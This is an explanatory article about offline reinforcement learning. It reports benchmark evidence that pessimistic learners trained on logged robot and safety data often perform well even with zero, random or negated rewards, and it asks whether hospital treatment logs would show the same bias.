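These scores are from 2023, so they are more useful for testing the explanation than for judging current algorithms, and they fit the explanation fairly well. Hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so most of their logs have a length bias. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality, and policies trained with wrong rewards do little better than imitation except on the expert log, where imitation is already good enough.

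The reward can matter more when the data are more varied, as in the medium-replay logs. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on hopper's medium-replay log and 84.8 on its medium log. With the negative reward, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. A varied log contains better behaviour to learn from but also more ways to stay upright without moving forward, and which of these the policy learns depends on the reward.

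Adding expert data to the halfcheetah log had a similar effect. It raised the score with the true reward from 51.2 to 91.5, while the score with the negative reward stayed at 41. Li and colleagues point out that collecting data that are as exploratory as possible, as researchers usually advise, can backfire without a good reward.

One way to estimate positive bias is to divide the best possible score by the gap between it and the worst score from the three wrong rewards. With a best possible score of 100, the estimate is 100/8.5, or about 12, for hopper's medium log and about 2 for its medium-replay log. This method requires true scores, which a hospital doesn't have. Testing three wrong rewards also doesn't show what the most damaging reward would do.

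The Meta-World results were more mixed. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with a zero reward and 92% with the negative of the true reward, compared with 58% for imitation. On the hand-insert task, it succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward but only 36% with a zero reward.

### Where the true reward still had an influence

Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the hopper or walker2d falls from the log before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise the log would include falls as valid endings, and a policy could fall over while staying within the data. The runs with the true reward kept those steps, so the two groups of runs differ in more than the reward.

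They therefore ran an extra comparison, using the true reward with the falls removed. The table shows all the results for walker2d's medium log.

| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
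| Conservative Q-learning | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision transformer | 76.6 | not run | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

Once the falls are removed from the data, conservative Q-learning fails as completely with the true reward as with wrong ones, so its low scores don't show that it is especially sensitive to the reward. Li and colleagues think that removing the falls made its training unstable.

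The extra comparison also weakens one of the most striking results. On a log of random hopper behaviour, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and between 18.4 and 30.5 with wrong rewards. Removing the falls from the data raised the score with the true reward to 18.8, so much of the apparent benefit of a wrong reward came from preparing the data differently.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the algorithm's settings. For each log and each reward, they tried up to four levels of caution and kept the one whose policies earned the highest true score. On 10 of the 15 D4RL logs, they chose a more cautious setting of ATAC for the negative reward than for the true one, and they never chose a less cautious one. This makes sense because a misleading reward takes more caution to overcome. But a hospital with a wrong reward wouldn't know that it needed the extra caution.

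Li and colleagues changed the Meta-World tasks so that an episode ends when the arm succeeds, and the learner treats success as a state that lasts forever. They note that the original version, where every episode runs for 500 steps, generally has no positive bias.

### In the log, or common in the log

Staying inside the support is a much weaker requirement than matching how often people took each action. In the three-action example, C is in the support because clinicians chose it ten times. The constrained problem therefore allows the policy "always C", which is the best solution at equal weights. Every episode lasts one step, so there is no length bias.

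Whether this matters depends on the true reward. If the true reward is 0.6 for C and 0.5 for A and B, any policy that stays within the data is within 0.1 of the best, so the log is 10-positively biased for every possible reward. If C has a side effect that makes its true reward −1, training with a wrong reward can produce a policy 1.5 below the best, and the log's positive bias falls to about 0.7. The log is identical in both cases, so we can't calculate its positive bias from the log alone.

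To keep the policy away from C, the learner needs a penalty for rarity, such as the 1/√n term in the previous section. In the grid, however, such a penalty on logged steps alone would favour the lava route, which is four times as common as the route to the key. A KL penalty with zero rewards would make the agent copy the log and walk into lava 80% of the time. The agent avoids the lava because running out of data has a low value, not because it stays close to common behaviour.

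Support is also hard to define for patient records. One charting error can put an action in the support. If no two patients have identical readings, the algorithm's definition of similar patients determines whether the log covers an action.

### Deleting data instead of changing the reward

If a pessimistic learner stays inside its data, a designer can influence the policy by choosing which data to keep. In the three-action example, the designer could delete the ten episodes of C and leave the weights equal, and the policy would then take A or B. This resembles the list of acceptable actions that Banihashem and colleagues use, but the designer doesn't have to change the reward or know how the environment works. The learner must be pessimistic, because a learner that extrapolates from the features could still give C a value of 0.6.

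Li and colleagues tested this idea on 16 logs from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary task reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full log and the costs, did so on seven.

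On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, both filtered learners exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.4 to 6. The theory requires that some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, but deleting steps may remove every logged way forward from some places. Li and colleagues suspect that the circle logs are just hard to learn from, since other methods also struggled. They describe the results as preliminary, with three runs per task.

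Filtering is riskier when outcomes are partly random. In the hopper simulator, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so deleting a fall also deletes the action that caused it. In the earlier weaning example, deleting the ten deaths would leave 90 of the 100 early extubations in the log, so early extubation would stay in the support.

The designer would do better to keep the step that led to each death and treat it as a dead end, like the lava. The 10% chance of a very low value would then lower a pessimistic learner's estimate for early extubation. Or the designer could delete all early extubations of that kind of patient from the data, whatever the outcome.

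### Later checks of the same effect

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found that replacing the rewards with zeros or a constant gave similar or better results on many standard logs. They found that the reward does matter when the data are highly variable or come from several tasks, which agrees with the medium-replay results.

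Researchers who learn rewards from people's preferences have since used this effect to screen their test logs. If policies trained on a log do well even with a wrong reward, a high score on that log isn't evidence that a learned reward is good. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore applies the same three wrong rewards to each log. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World logs on which algorithms can't learn when the rewards are random or constant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier Meta-World results, since those depended on ending episodes at success.

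*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for implicit Q-learning trained with the true rewards and with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, these are the upper and lower limits, respectively, for the scores of policies trained on learned rewards. The paper also notes that the reward has little effect on what algorithms learn when the dataset contains only expert demonstrations.

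An analyst with a hospital log could train one policy on the chosen reward, one on a reward of zero everywhere and one on the negative of the chosen reward, then count how many recommendations change. If few do, the log and the algorithm are determining the treatment and adjusting the reward's weights won't have much effect, though this wouldn't show whether the treatment is good.

### Do hospital logs meet the conditions?

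Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where data may have a positive bias, because qualified people make the decisions and intervene before disasters. This is plausible for actions that no clinician would consider. It is less convincing for choices like when to extubate, where clinicians differ. The log then contains several ways of treating the same patient, much as the medium-replay logs contain several ways of controlling the same robot.

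One of the proofs also has a gap when clinicians differ. For episodes of fixed length, Li and colleagues state that data from several policies are positively biased if every trajectory that runs to the end was nearly as good as possible. But a policy can combine parts of different trajectories. Suppose one clinician treats patients well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, and another does the reverse. If each good half-day is worth 1 and each bad one 0, every logged day is worth 1, which is 1 less than the best possible day. A policy trained on a wrong reward could combine the two bad halves and earn 0 while taking only actions that appear in the data. The result holds if everyone in the log follows the same policy.

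Length of stay is a poor guide to the quality of intensive care. Patients who stay longest are often the sickest, and a short stay may end in recovery or death. If the analyst treats discharge as the point where the data end, pessimism favours policies that keep patients in hospital. If the analyst marks both discharge and death as valid endings, a policy can stay inside the data by letting patients die. To get the right bias, the analyst has to mark discharge as a good ending and death as a bad one, which amounts to writing a simple survival reward.

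Keeping the policy close to the data can be undesirable. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily correct them. Suppose clinicians have never given one group of patients adequate pain relief. Even if a designer added a large reward for relieving pain, the learner would still avoid the doses those patients need, because the log has no record of anyone in that group receiving them.
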